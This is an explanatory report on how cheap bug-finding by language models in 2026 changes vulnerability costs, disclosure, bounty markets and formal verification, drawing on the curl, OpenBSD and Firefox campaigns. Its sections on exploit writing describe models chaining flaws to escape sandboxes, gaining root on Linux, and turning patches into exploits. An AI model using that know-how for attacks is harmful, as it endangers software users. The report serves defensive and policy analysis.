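# Cheap bug-finding by AI models: effects on software security economics, liability and formal verification

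## Vulnerabilities, the ways of finding them, and who pays for them

A software vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security property, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. Large programs nearly always contain some, and finding them in well-maintained code used to take scarce specialists a long time. In 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became good at finding them for a small fraction of the former cost. Both software makers and attackers can run these models, so it is not obvious who gains. It is also unclear what the law should require of a software maker once any maker could have run the same scan. Formal verification means mathematically proving that a program meets a precise requirement, and cheap bug-finding could either make it unnecessary or increase demand for it.

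### From bug to installed fix

Suppose a photo viewer opens an image format that stores a caption as a two-byte number L followed by L bytes of text. The programmer set aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption and wrote code that reads L and then copies L bytes into that space. The code never compares L with 256, or with the number of bytes left in the file. Ordinary photos open normally, but a photo whose L is 5,000 makes the viewer write far past the end of the space, over whatever the program stores next to it. This breaks memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Such flaws turn up even in very well-studied code. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes an out-of-bounds read and write that an AI system found in 2025 in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

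The viewer now has a vulnerability, but nobody yet has an exploit, meaning working code or steps that use the vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. An input that crashes a program may be of no use to an attacker, and an exploit that works in a test setup may fail against a hardened target (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*).

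Suppose an outside researcher finds the unchecked length first. She has a candidate report, an unconfirmed suspicion that a vulnerability exists, and she sends it privately to whoever maintains the viewer. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* gives a fair picture of what maintainers want. They want the report sent directly to the people responsible for that part of the code, copied to the security team and normally kept off public lists. Ideally, it includes a tested fix they can merge at once and any stopgap that would protect users in the meantime.

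The maintainers then triage the report by reproducing the problem, checking whether somebody has already reported it and judging its severity. Remediation comes next and covers writing, reviewing, releasing and installing a fix. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a file-transfer tool and library with perhaps thirty billion installations. In *ignore the slop* and neighbouring posts, he says that for each report he has to verify the claim, assess its importance, write the patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and correspond with the reporter and the rest of the team throughout.

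The patch for the photo viewer consists of two comparisons, but someone still has to release it, usually together with other fixes. The curl team, for example, brought version 8.23.0 forward by a few weeks, to 14 October 2026, because of one significant flaw, and included fixes for twenty-one lesser vulnerabilities in the same release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

Every user then has to install the fix. Releasing it creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. The patch gap is the time between the moment a flaw becomes discoverable from a fix or disclosure and the moment users have installed the fix. A flaw is a zero-day while no fix exists, either because the maker does not know of the flaw or has not got to it. Attackers make heavy use of zero-days. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites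 a 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that put the mean time-to-exploit at minus seven days. This means that, among the flaws attackers exploited, the attack came on average a week before the patch.

### Ways of searching

In human review, the oldest method, a person reads the code and asks what could go wrong. Anyone who followed L from the file to the copy would see the missing comparison, but only if they were looking at that line. curl alone has 176,000 lines of C, which by Stenberg's count contain 12 percent more words than *War and Peace*.

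Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a copy whose length comes from a file. They can cover every line, but they also flag copies that are safe because an earlier function checks the length, and a person has to sort those out.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutate them further, an approach that the tool AFL made popular. A fuzzer would probably crash the photo viewer quickly, since almost any large L triggers the crash, and the crashing file proves that the bug exists. It would be much less likely to find a bug that showed one customer's captions to another, because nothing crashes.

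In automated auditing, a language model searches code for vulnerabilities, usually with testing tools. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a loop in which the model studies a library, writes the small programs that connect it to a fuzzer, runs the fuzzer, interprets the crashes and proposes fixes. It also suggests that models suit this work because most vulnerabilities people discover each year are variants of known patterns, and training helps models spot such variants at scale. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, in an essay that the developer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted, expected much high-impact research to consist of giving an AI agent a source tree and typing "find me zero days".

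With any bug-finding method, a finding that someone has reproduced shows that a flaw exists. An empty result is much less conclusive, because the code may be clean or the search may have missed the flaw, and the result alone doesn't show which. CSET notes that when a model tries and fails to exploit a patched program, this is some evidence that the patch works, but not proof that the program is secure.

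### What a proof adds

Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, turned this into a slogan half a century ago: testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that in the same text Dijkstra allowed an exception for a function with finitely many inputs, where one can try them all. This helps little in practice. The photo viewer's length field has 65,536 possible values, which a laptop could try easily, but a file of only twenty bytes has 2^160 possible contents, or about 10^48.

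Formal verification gets around the counting. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification on every input the proof covers, and the specification is the precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. For the caption reader, and taking the caption to sit at the start of the file, a specification might run as follows. For every file of n bytes:

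- the code reads only those n bytes and writes only within the 256 bytes set aside for the caption;
- the code always finishes;
- if n ≥ 2, L ≤ 256 and 2 + L ≤ n, the code returns exactly the L bytes that follow the length field;
- otherwise it rejects the file.

An attempt to prove this of the faulty code fails at the copy instruction, where the bug is, because the proof requires L ≤ 256 and nothing earlier in the program guarantees it. With the two comparisons added, the proof works for files of every length, including all 10^48 twenty-byte files, without anyone opening a photo.

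Engineers do this for real parsers. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) uses EverParse, a tool that turns a description of a data format into C code and proves that the code accesses only bytes inside its input, has no arithmetic overflows and always terminates. Those guarantees mostly rule out unsafe behavior. *VUPER* (2026), a verified parser for a compact message format used in network protocols, also guarantees that it interprets valid messages correctly, rejects malformed ones, and lets a program re-encode whatever it has parsed. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) does similar work for CBOR, a binary format with growing industrial use, and its toolchain has generated verified code for cryptographically signed objects and for a secure-boot protocol.

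Rice's theorem holds that no algorithm can decide every non-trivial property of every program. CSET correctly cites it as a limit on vulnerability discovery that AI will not remove, but the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Proving properties of one parser that was written with the proof in mind is much easier than deciding them for arbitrary code.

The guarantee is limited because every proof has a trusted base of things it assumes are correct, including the proof checker, the model of the hardware and any unproved code around the parser. A proof of memory safety also covers only memory safety. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the curl team had confirmed in 2026 by November, and that the rest were other kinds of mistakes.

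### Why makers shipped flawed software anyway

Most of these methods are decades old, and makers could have used more of them than they did. The best-known explanation is in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who helped found the economics of information security. He blamed incentives at least as much as technology, and his first example was cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.

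Software makers have been in the same position as the British banks. If the photo viewer lets an intruder in, the customer loses the data, while the maker loses some reputation at worst. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Some of the cost falls on strangers. Anderson relays the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Shipping now and repairing later is also rational for a company whose product becomes more valuable as more people use it, because an early lead tends to grow.

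Customers could still reward careful makers by paying more, if they could tell which makers were careful. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. In its model, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of at most p/2 and are worth at most three quarters of p to buyers, so nobody buys at any price.

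In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore applied the argument to software, but noted that while the seller of a used car knows what is wrong with it, a software maker often does not know how secure its own product is. Certificates did not fix this. Under the Common Criteria, an official scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluator, and Anderson complained that this led vendors to shop around for the easiest one. Anderson and Moore cite a study of websites in which about 3 percent of all sites were malicious, compared with 8 percent of those with a certificate from one large vendor. They suggested that a better measure of a product's security is the cost of finding a new vulnerability in it. Language models have now cut that cost for both good and bad products.

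The highest published prices were on the attackers' side. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Google's reward programme for outside researchers paid a little over $17 million in total in 2025. Curl's bounty programme paid just over $90,000 for 81 findings in seven years, or roughly $1,100 each, according to the security company AISLE. The comparison is loose because a broker buys an exclusive, working exploit, while a bounty programme buys a report, but the difference in price would still have mattered to a skilled person choosing a buyer.

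Anderson also thought that the arithmetic favoured attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. In his made-up example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only about 1 percent. This is 1 − e^(−T/m), where T is the defender's testing time and m is the average of a billion hours. Anderson gives the chance as 10 percent, which would take some hundred million hours of testing, so his slip understates his case.

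This holds only if bugs are very numerous and rediscovery (two parties independently finding the same vulnerability) is rare. Anderson also saw ways out. One change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs, or engineers might make the security-critical part of a system so small that they could find every bug in it. He did not expect such a small core any time soon, because it would make life harder for the application developers whom platform companies need to attract.

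### The turn in 2026

Language models were at first a nuisance to maintainers. Through 2025 people sent curl a growing number of machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist, which developers call slop, and on 1 February 2026 the project ended its bounty. Stenberg already had mixed views, because AI tools had also caught flaws that other tools missed, as Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By April the slop had gone. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent of them described a genuine vulnerability, a share at or above the 2024 level. Willison (2026) also republished a comment by Willy Tarreau about the Linux kernel's security list, which had gone from two or three reports a week to about ten, with slop making up the increase, and then to five or ten a day, most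 of them correct. Aas (2026), writing for the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, said in July that model-written reports, which were probably slop in 2025, now probably have a real bug behind them, though often with the severity wrong. Real bugs are often not vulnerabilities, however. In November a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and found that the patch proposed in the last report would have created the flaw it was meant to fix.

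## What it costs to find, confirm and fix a flaw with a language model

The curl team had to read all 45 of Anthropic's reports to get five vulnerabilities. The meaning of a price "per bug" therefore depends on what counts as a bug and whose time the price includes. Pesoli and colleagues built a small accounting model to separate these meanings. It shows what the money is spent on but does not predict market prices.

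### The cost model

The model splits a bug-hunting campaign into five costs:

total cost = G + V + I + R + T

G is the cost of generating candidate reports. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. For a campaign of q runs,

G = q × (a × p + b × r) + K

where a and b are the average numbers of tokens read and written per run, p and r are the prices per token read and written, and K covers everything else, such as the machines that build and run the software. In spring 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for its model Claude Opus 4.6. As an illustration, a run that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $10 + $5 = $15.

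V is the cost of validation, which means reproducing each candidate and throwing out duplicates. If each of N candidates takes h hours of work by a person who costs w dollars an hour, then V = N × h × w.

The other three costs arise only for candidates that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities. If s is the genuine share, there are N × s of those. I is the cost of showing impact, meaning whether an attacker could really use the flaw. R is the cost of packaging a fix, with a patch, tests and an explanation that a reviewer can follow. T is the cost at the receiving end of prioritising the flaw, handling its disclosure, reviewing the patch and releasing it. Each of the three is again a number of hours times a wage. This gives

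cost per validated finding = (G + V) / (N × s)

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

For someone who needs flaws with proven impact, the cost is (G + V + I) / (N × s × e), where e is the share of genuine vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

Substituting N × h × w for V turns the first formula into G / (N × s) + h × w / s. Cheaper tokens reduce only the first term, so even if tokens were free, each validated finding would still cost h × w / s. Halving the genuine share, s, would double that cost. Fixing the flaw adds R and T, which don't depend on the cost of finding it.

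The formulas leave out the time engineers take to build the search system. Pesoli and colleagues want future campaigns to publish that time separately, along with the cost of failed runs and the hours maintainers spend.

### OpenBSD and Firefox

The best-known public figures come from a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search, which the team ran at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company initially gave only to selected partners. The model first graded every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The team then ran separate copies of the model on the promising files, in a container cut off from the internet, and told them little more than to find a vulnerability. Each copy read code, ran the program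 to check possible flaws, and produced either a report or nothing. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

A thousand of these runs cost under $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine, plus several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, so anyone who wants the same result has to pay for all thousand.

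Pesoli and colleagues instead divide the total bill by the number of findings. They read "several dozen" as 24 to 48, which gives at most $833 or $417 per finding. If there were 60 findings, the maximum would fall to $333. These figures cover only G, and any duplicates or harmless bugs among the findings would raise the cost per genuine vulnerability. The crash was the most serious flaw the campaign found, so a buyer who wanted only one flaw that serious would probably need to budget closer to $20,000 than the average, though this estimate rests on a single campaign. Pesoli and colleagues think the flaw's age adds little to its value, because an old bug can be unreachable or useless, and others may have known of it privately.

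Unlike the OpenBSD figures, those from a trial on Firefox include a count of what the recipient accepted. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. These yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. The genuine share s was 22/112, or about 20 percent, and Mozilla handled about five reports per vulnerability and eight per high-severity vulnerability.

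At first, Anthropic's researchers reproduced each crash by hand before reporting it. By the time they filed the first report, the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then asked them to send everything in bulk without validating each item, which moved much of V from the finder to the maintainer.

Neither company published the token bill or the hours, so Pesoli and colleagues used assumptions. If each of the 112 reports takes between half an hour and two hours to validate, at $100 to $250 an hour, the validation cost V is between 112 × 0.5 × $100 = $5,600 and 112 × 2 × $250 = $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. An assumed token bill of $5,000 to $20,000 adds $227 to $909 per vulnerability. The total is roughly $480 to $3,450 per validated vulnerability, and human validation accounts for more than half of it at both ends of the range. The wages and hours are guesses,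 but validation would be a minor cost only if they were far too high.

### What counts as a genuine finding

Carlini and colleagues count the same 112 Firefox reports as a perfect score because Mozilla confirmed every one as a real bug. Of those bugs, 22 were vulnerabilities. In the curl scan, 91 percent of the reports described real bugs, but only 11 percent described vulnerabilities.

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates in open-source software by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before triage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2 percent. The confirmed ones include flaws that somebody else had already reported, and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, they fall outside what the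 project tries to defend against. A maintainer might well class many of those as ordinary bugs. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure. By the same date, it knew of 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws.

The sixth of the candidates that have been reviewed may also be more likely to be real than the rest. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, published in September, reports this caveat from the software supply-chain company Echo, which looked at an earlier count in which reviewers had confirmed 90.8 percent of 1,900 candidates. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) doubts the high confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger marked 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and 202 as fixed. A withdrawn finding isn't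 necessarily false, but a rate above 90 percent is still surprising given those counts.

The choice of definition greatly changes the cost. For example, if validating a candidate takes one hour at $150, h × w / s is about $159 per finding when the genuine share is 94.2 percent and about $1,350 when it is curl's 11 percent.

Validation is easiest for memory errors. AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, shows almost immediately whether such a bug is real. Carlini and colleagues encountered no false positives with it in a search of the video library FFmpeg that cost about $10,000. They concede that they lose this near-perfect test for errors that don't crash the program, such as a login check that admits the wrong person. Stenberg estimates that non-memory errors make up most of curl's vulnerabilities.

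### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla reduced the hours spent on each candidate flaw by making testing part of the search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the system that used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be practical. After Anthropic's first reports arrived in February, Mozilla's engineers built a harness, a program that gives a model a task and tools, on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure.

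The model studied an assigned file, identified a possible flaw, wrote a test case to trigger it, ran the test, and either rejected the idea or explained the flaw. The surrounding software started many virtual machines in parallel, gave each one a file to search, and collected the results. Other parts of the pipeline compared the findings with known bugs and entered them into Mozilla's usual system for tracking and triage. People chose where to look, with help from automated signals. They also adjusted the prompts, judged severity, and saw each patch through review, testing and release. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

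Mozilla found it trivial to swap in a stronger model once the pipeline existed, and says that each upgrade improved the whole pipeline. But the pipeline is specific to Firefox and took many rounds of adjustment with the engineers who received the bugs. The formulas leave out the cost of this work, which also makes it hard to isolate the model's contribution. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) points out that Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. However, the Opus flaws came from Anthropic's simpler set-up and the Mythos flaws from Mozilla's own harness, so the comparison reflects a better pipeline as well as a better model.

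### How accurate the severity ratings are

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It is deliberately cautious and rates a memory error high on its symptoms alone if ordinary browsing can trigger it. Mozilla generally doesn't spend time building an exploit to test such a flaw, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could use it to take over a computer.

The model tends to rate severity too high, and the size of the error depends on who checks. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports and were within one level in 98 percent. In May, Anthropic had results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6 percent of them as real, but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. Maintainers gave lower ratings still. Among the ledger entries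 with both ratings, Garrity found that Claude had put 91.5 percent in the top two classes, while the maintainers had put 51.3 percent there.

Help Net Security's account covers 27 flaws that had received CVE identifiers, the standard public catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities. The model's severity rating differed from the final one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. One of the others was in Temporal Server, a system for running long business processes. The model described an attacker who could control other customers' workflows, but the maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Another was in the storage server MinIO, whose maintainers rated it medium because the attack needs an existing administrator's token and allows only reading.

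Both corrections depend on how people run the software, which is hard to see in source code. This may also explain the good results in April, since a contractor working from the same code and the same report could easily share the model's blind spot. The sample is small, though, and its selection exaggerates the pattern, because the model had rated 23 of the 27 flaws high or critical and a "critical" rating can only be wrong by being too high. Even so, a maintainer who followed the model's order would fairly often spend the first days on the wrong flaws, and that time should be counted in T.

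### Prices in autumn 2026

Newer figures for G are far lower than those from spring, although they concern a different target. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (November 2026) compares models that search compiled parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model ran twelve campaigns with the same allowance of output tokens. The most productive model, Sol, found 116 distinct bugs. With the first million output tokens of each campaign, it found 51 bugs in total for $1,500, or about $29 each. Claude Opus found 56 with three million tokens per campaign, at 6.7 times that total cost, or about $180 each.

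DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose weights anybody can download, was the cheapest at $11 per bug. Its 19 bugs cost about $210, and the paper estimates that bounty programmes would pay $68,000 for them, though nobody received that money. The cost per bug is an average, and finding each further bug gets much more expensive as a search continues. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, found 18 bugs in its first million tokens per campaign, six in the second and one in the third. If its tokens cost the same throughout, the last bug cost 18 times as much as each of the first 18 did on average.

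At the other extreme, Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* puts continuous scanning at about $41,700 in tokens per full-time employee per month, or $500,000 a year. Tenable also found the model's output noisy and in need of heavy validation, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security scanners of its own. Its figure is compatible with an $11 bug because the cost of scanning grows with the amount of code and the number of scans, and rescanning clean code costs money and finds nothing. Between these extremes, Help Net Security estimates that a vulnerability worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars to find, with no guarantee that it will be serious.

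### From a finding to a working exploit

An attacker has no fix to write or release, and so avoids R and T. But the attacker must pay I and can use only exploitable flaws, so the cost of each usable flaw depends heavily on the share e. For example, if one genuine vulnerability in ten is exploitable, each usable one carries the search and validation costs of ten.

Firefox runs a web page's code inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine. Mozilla notes that real attackers generally need to chain several exploits to get through the sandbox and then past the operating system's protections. In the harness logs, its engineers saw the models make many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years. A design change that Mozilla had made in response to those earlier escapes blocked every attempt.

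Brokers pay millions for complete chains. Crowdfense, which offered up to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, reportedly also offered up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Apple's Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome. Prices had risen as the makers hardened their products. According to Pesoli and colleagues, a buyer pays for exclusive, reliable and unnoticed access, and considers whether a stolen password would work as well. The cost of production limits how many chains come to market, but it is only one influence on the price, so a fall in G can leave the price of a chain almost unchanged.

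The early experiments fitted this view well. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox and asked it to write exploits. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, at roughly $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other protections, so a normal Firefox would have stopped them. The researchers concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it.

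In April, a month after that test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a similar one, with 250 attempts on 50 known Firefox flaws, again without the sandbox. It produced 181 working exploits, where Opus 4.6 had produced two. They also had the model write exploits against fully defended systems. It used one known Linux flaw to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine, in half a day and for under $1,000. In another case, it chained four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also made several thousand passes over the Linux kernel and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any into a working remote exploit.

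Exploits have also quickly become cheaper to make, but by very different amounts depending on the target's defences. Nobody has published what a complete browser exploit chain costs to make with a model, and that cost can't be inferred from a broker's price of $3 million or from a $1,000 Linux exploit.

Bounty programmes have started to adjust. Google's payouts to outside researchers rose by more than 40 percent in 2025, and the company has since changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the reports it finds most valuable. Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split. Reports of unconfirmed flaws would lose value, while those with a reliable reproduction, tests and a patch would earn more because they save the recipient time. Brokers would continue to pay separately for working exploit chains. This forecast is plausible, but so far the only evidence for it is one company's change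 to its rewards.

### Decoys that use up an attacker's budget

Attackers also have to validate the flaws they suspect, and a September 2026 experiment measured how much that slows them down. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first examined 300 runs in which an AI agent based on the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Checking a suspicion cost 11.1 times as much as forming one, and checking took up 73.8 percent of the running time. On average, the agent formed 32 suspicions per run and started to check 24 of them. It abandoned 63 percent of the checks it began.

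The researchers then built RedHerring, a tool that adds decoys to a program. Each decoy looks like a known kind of vulnerability, with a path from outside input to a dangerous operation, but the path leads through a condition that no input can meet. In one version, the condition concerns square numbers. For example, it might require that x² leave remainder 17 when divided by 21. A defender who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can see that this never happens, because a square divided by 3 leaves remainder 0 or 1, while 17 leaves 2. Anybody could also check this by trying every case, but if 21 is replaced with the product of two enormous secret primes, somebody who sees only the product has no known practical way to rule out a solution.

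Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of 70 test cases from 33 projects and gave five models three hours per case, with and without decoys. They counted only real flaws that a model proved with a crash. The decoys reduced these discoveries by 38.7 percent for GLM-5.3, the least affected model, and by 60.4 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash, the most affected. The models that spent the largest share of their effort on decoys lost the most discoveries. When the researchers warned Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys, it still found 37.2 percent fewer flaws than it did in clean code with the same warning. The warning alone also made it find fewer flaws in clean code, presumably because it treated some real flaws as possible decoys.

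Adding the decoys took about 69 minutes per test case, enlarged the source code by 13.8 percent and slowed the programs by less than 1 percent. In open-source projects, honest outside researchers would also waste effort on the decoys and might report them to the maintainers. All five models were Chinese, so the results don't show how the strongest American ones would do. The experiment also fixed the attacker's budget. If discoveries rose in proportion to spending, an attacker could make up the loss by spending 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. Grok's shrinking returns suggest that the real multiple is higher, but a well-funded attacker could probably afford it at autumn 2026 token prices.

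## Three views on who gains from cheap bug-finding

Cheap bug-finding helps both software makers and attackers, so falling prices alone don't show who ends up better off. Some people expect makers to gain in the end. Others expect attackers to gain, perhaps for years. A third group thinks either effect will be smaller than one would expect from the headlines. Several writers hold different views for different kinds of software.

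### Defenders gain in the end

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which came out with Firefox 150 in April 2026, makes the boldest case that defenders gain. Mozilla had long assumed it could never eliminate all exploits, so it aimed to make them too expensive for any attacker without a practically unlimited budget. Attackers kept an edge because machines couldn't find all the bugs that people could. An attacker could have an expert spend months finding one bug that fuzzers had missed, while Mozilla would have needed such experts for every part of the browser. A model as good as those experts removes this edge by making every bug cheap to find, and Mozilla has so far seen no kind of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.

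Mozilla also has not seen the model find anything that an elite human researcher could not have found. This matters because the work would never end if each stronger model uncovered a new kind of flaw. Mozilla doubts this will happen, because people designed Firefox in modules they could reason about. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. This is one team's judgement about one model and one product, and a finite number can still be very large, as in Anderson's example of a product with a million bugs.

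Aas makes a similar argument in the essay for the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Each fix leaves a program with one fewer vulnerability, unless the fix adds a new one. Aas guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove as much as 95 percent of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Nobody can check that figure, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities exist. Aas also expects models to narrow the gap between rich and poor defenders. Google's Chrome has had far more resources for finding flaws than Firefox, and models are now helping considerably to close that gap.

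Software makers can also do more with a finding than attackers can. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier points out that a maker who fixes a flaw permanently denies it to every attacker. A maker can search the code during development, using the source code and help from the program's designers. Schneier expects models to become good at searching shipped programs for flaws without the source. That would expose commercial software to attackers, but outsiders would still find it hard to repair. Defenders can share their findings and costs, although attackers spread their costs too, since one flaw in a common library opens many targets.

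Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will "eventually" become a mainstay of defence, as fuzzers did, with software makers fixing bugs before new code ships. When the first fuzzers ran at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now central to defence, and a project called OSS-Fuzz runs them on important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues allow that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and warn that the transition may be tumultuous in any case. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because Mythos Preview, unlike fuzzers, writes exploits. Anthropic, which sells the models, also has an interest in the conclusion.

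Schneier's optimism depends on several unknowns. Models would have to write secure code and reliable patches, customers would have to install the patches quickly, and the remaining flaws would have to be scarce or hard to find. Attackers might also manipulate the defenders' AI systems, and he thinks it is unclear whether anyone can ever prevent that. Three weeks after the essay, he endorsed Mozilla's conclusion in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly. By June he saw little sign of this happening, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that "almost none" of the flaws Anthropic had reported finding had a patch, and complaining that the company refused to release details.

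Alex Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, gives a sharper reply in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. He argues that teams that fix a flood of flaws one at a time will fall behind or have no time for anything else. He once helped a team whose old web application let attackers insert their own commands into every database query. The team wrote a single safe function for sending queries instead of checking them one by one, then moved every query to it and had an automatic check reject any code that bypassed it. These steps fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back. By Gaynor's count, changes of this kind could deal with six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. He still thinks defenders can win, but by changing how they write software rather than by fixing flaws one at a time.

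### Attackers gain, perhaps for years

Attackers start from a strong position. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, wrote that they had held the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. The usual explanation is Anderson's, that they need only one way in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives this idea a mathematical form, which it calls an "OR-of-ANDs": every step on an attack path has to succeed, but any one path is enough. Suppose there are n paths of k steps each, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then

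chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − p^k)^n

A modest improvement at every step of an attack can greatly increase the chance of a breach. For example, 100 paths of three steps, each step with a 10 percent chance of success, give a breach chance of 9.5 percent. If a better tool doubles the chance at each step to 20 percent, the breach chance rises to 55 percent.

Defenders also have to do more work per flaw than attackers. According to CSET, a good fix has to deal with the root cause on every path that leads to it, without breaking the rest of the program or slowing it down. It then has to pass the maintainers' review and tests. An exploit has to work along only one path, and its author needs nobody's approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a similar imbalance in who can use AI tools. Hospitals or power companies can't easily adopt tools that lack standard quality checks, while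 attackers can use whatever works. The report doesn't settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that if the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford to use them on all their software, while attackers can still afford to search one part of it. The low prices of the Windows kernel search have since weakened this argument, though they apply only to the early finds.

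Attackers can also study fixes to learn where to look. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported in November that Google had found an AI tool designed to study patches and generate exploits from them. Attackers can also search for similar mistakes that the fix missed, so Aas advises makers to do that search themselves before they release anything. Attackers may not always need the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a developer's account of AI agents finding an exploit from a rough idea of the problem, well before the public patch. Keeping reports private until a fix is ready is much less effective if a rumour is enough to find an exploit.

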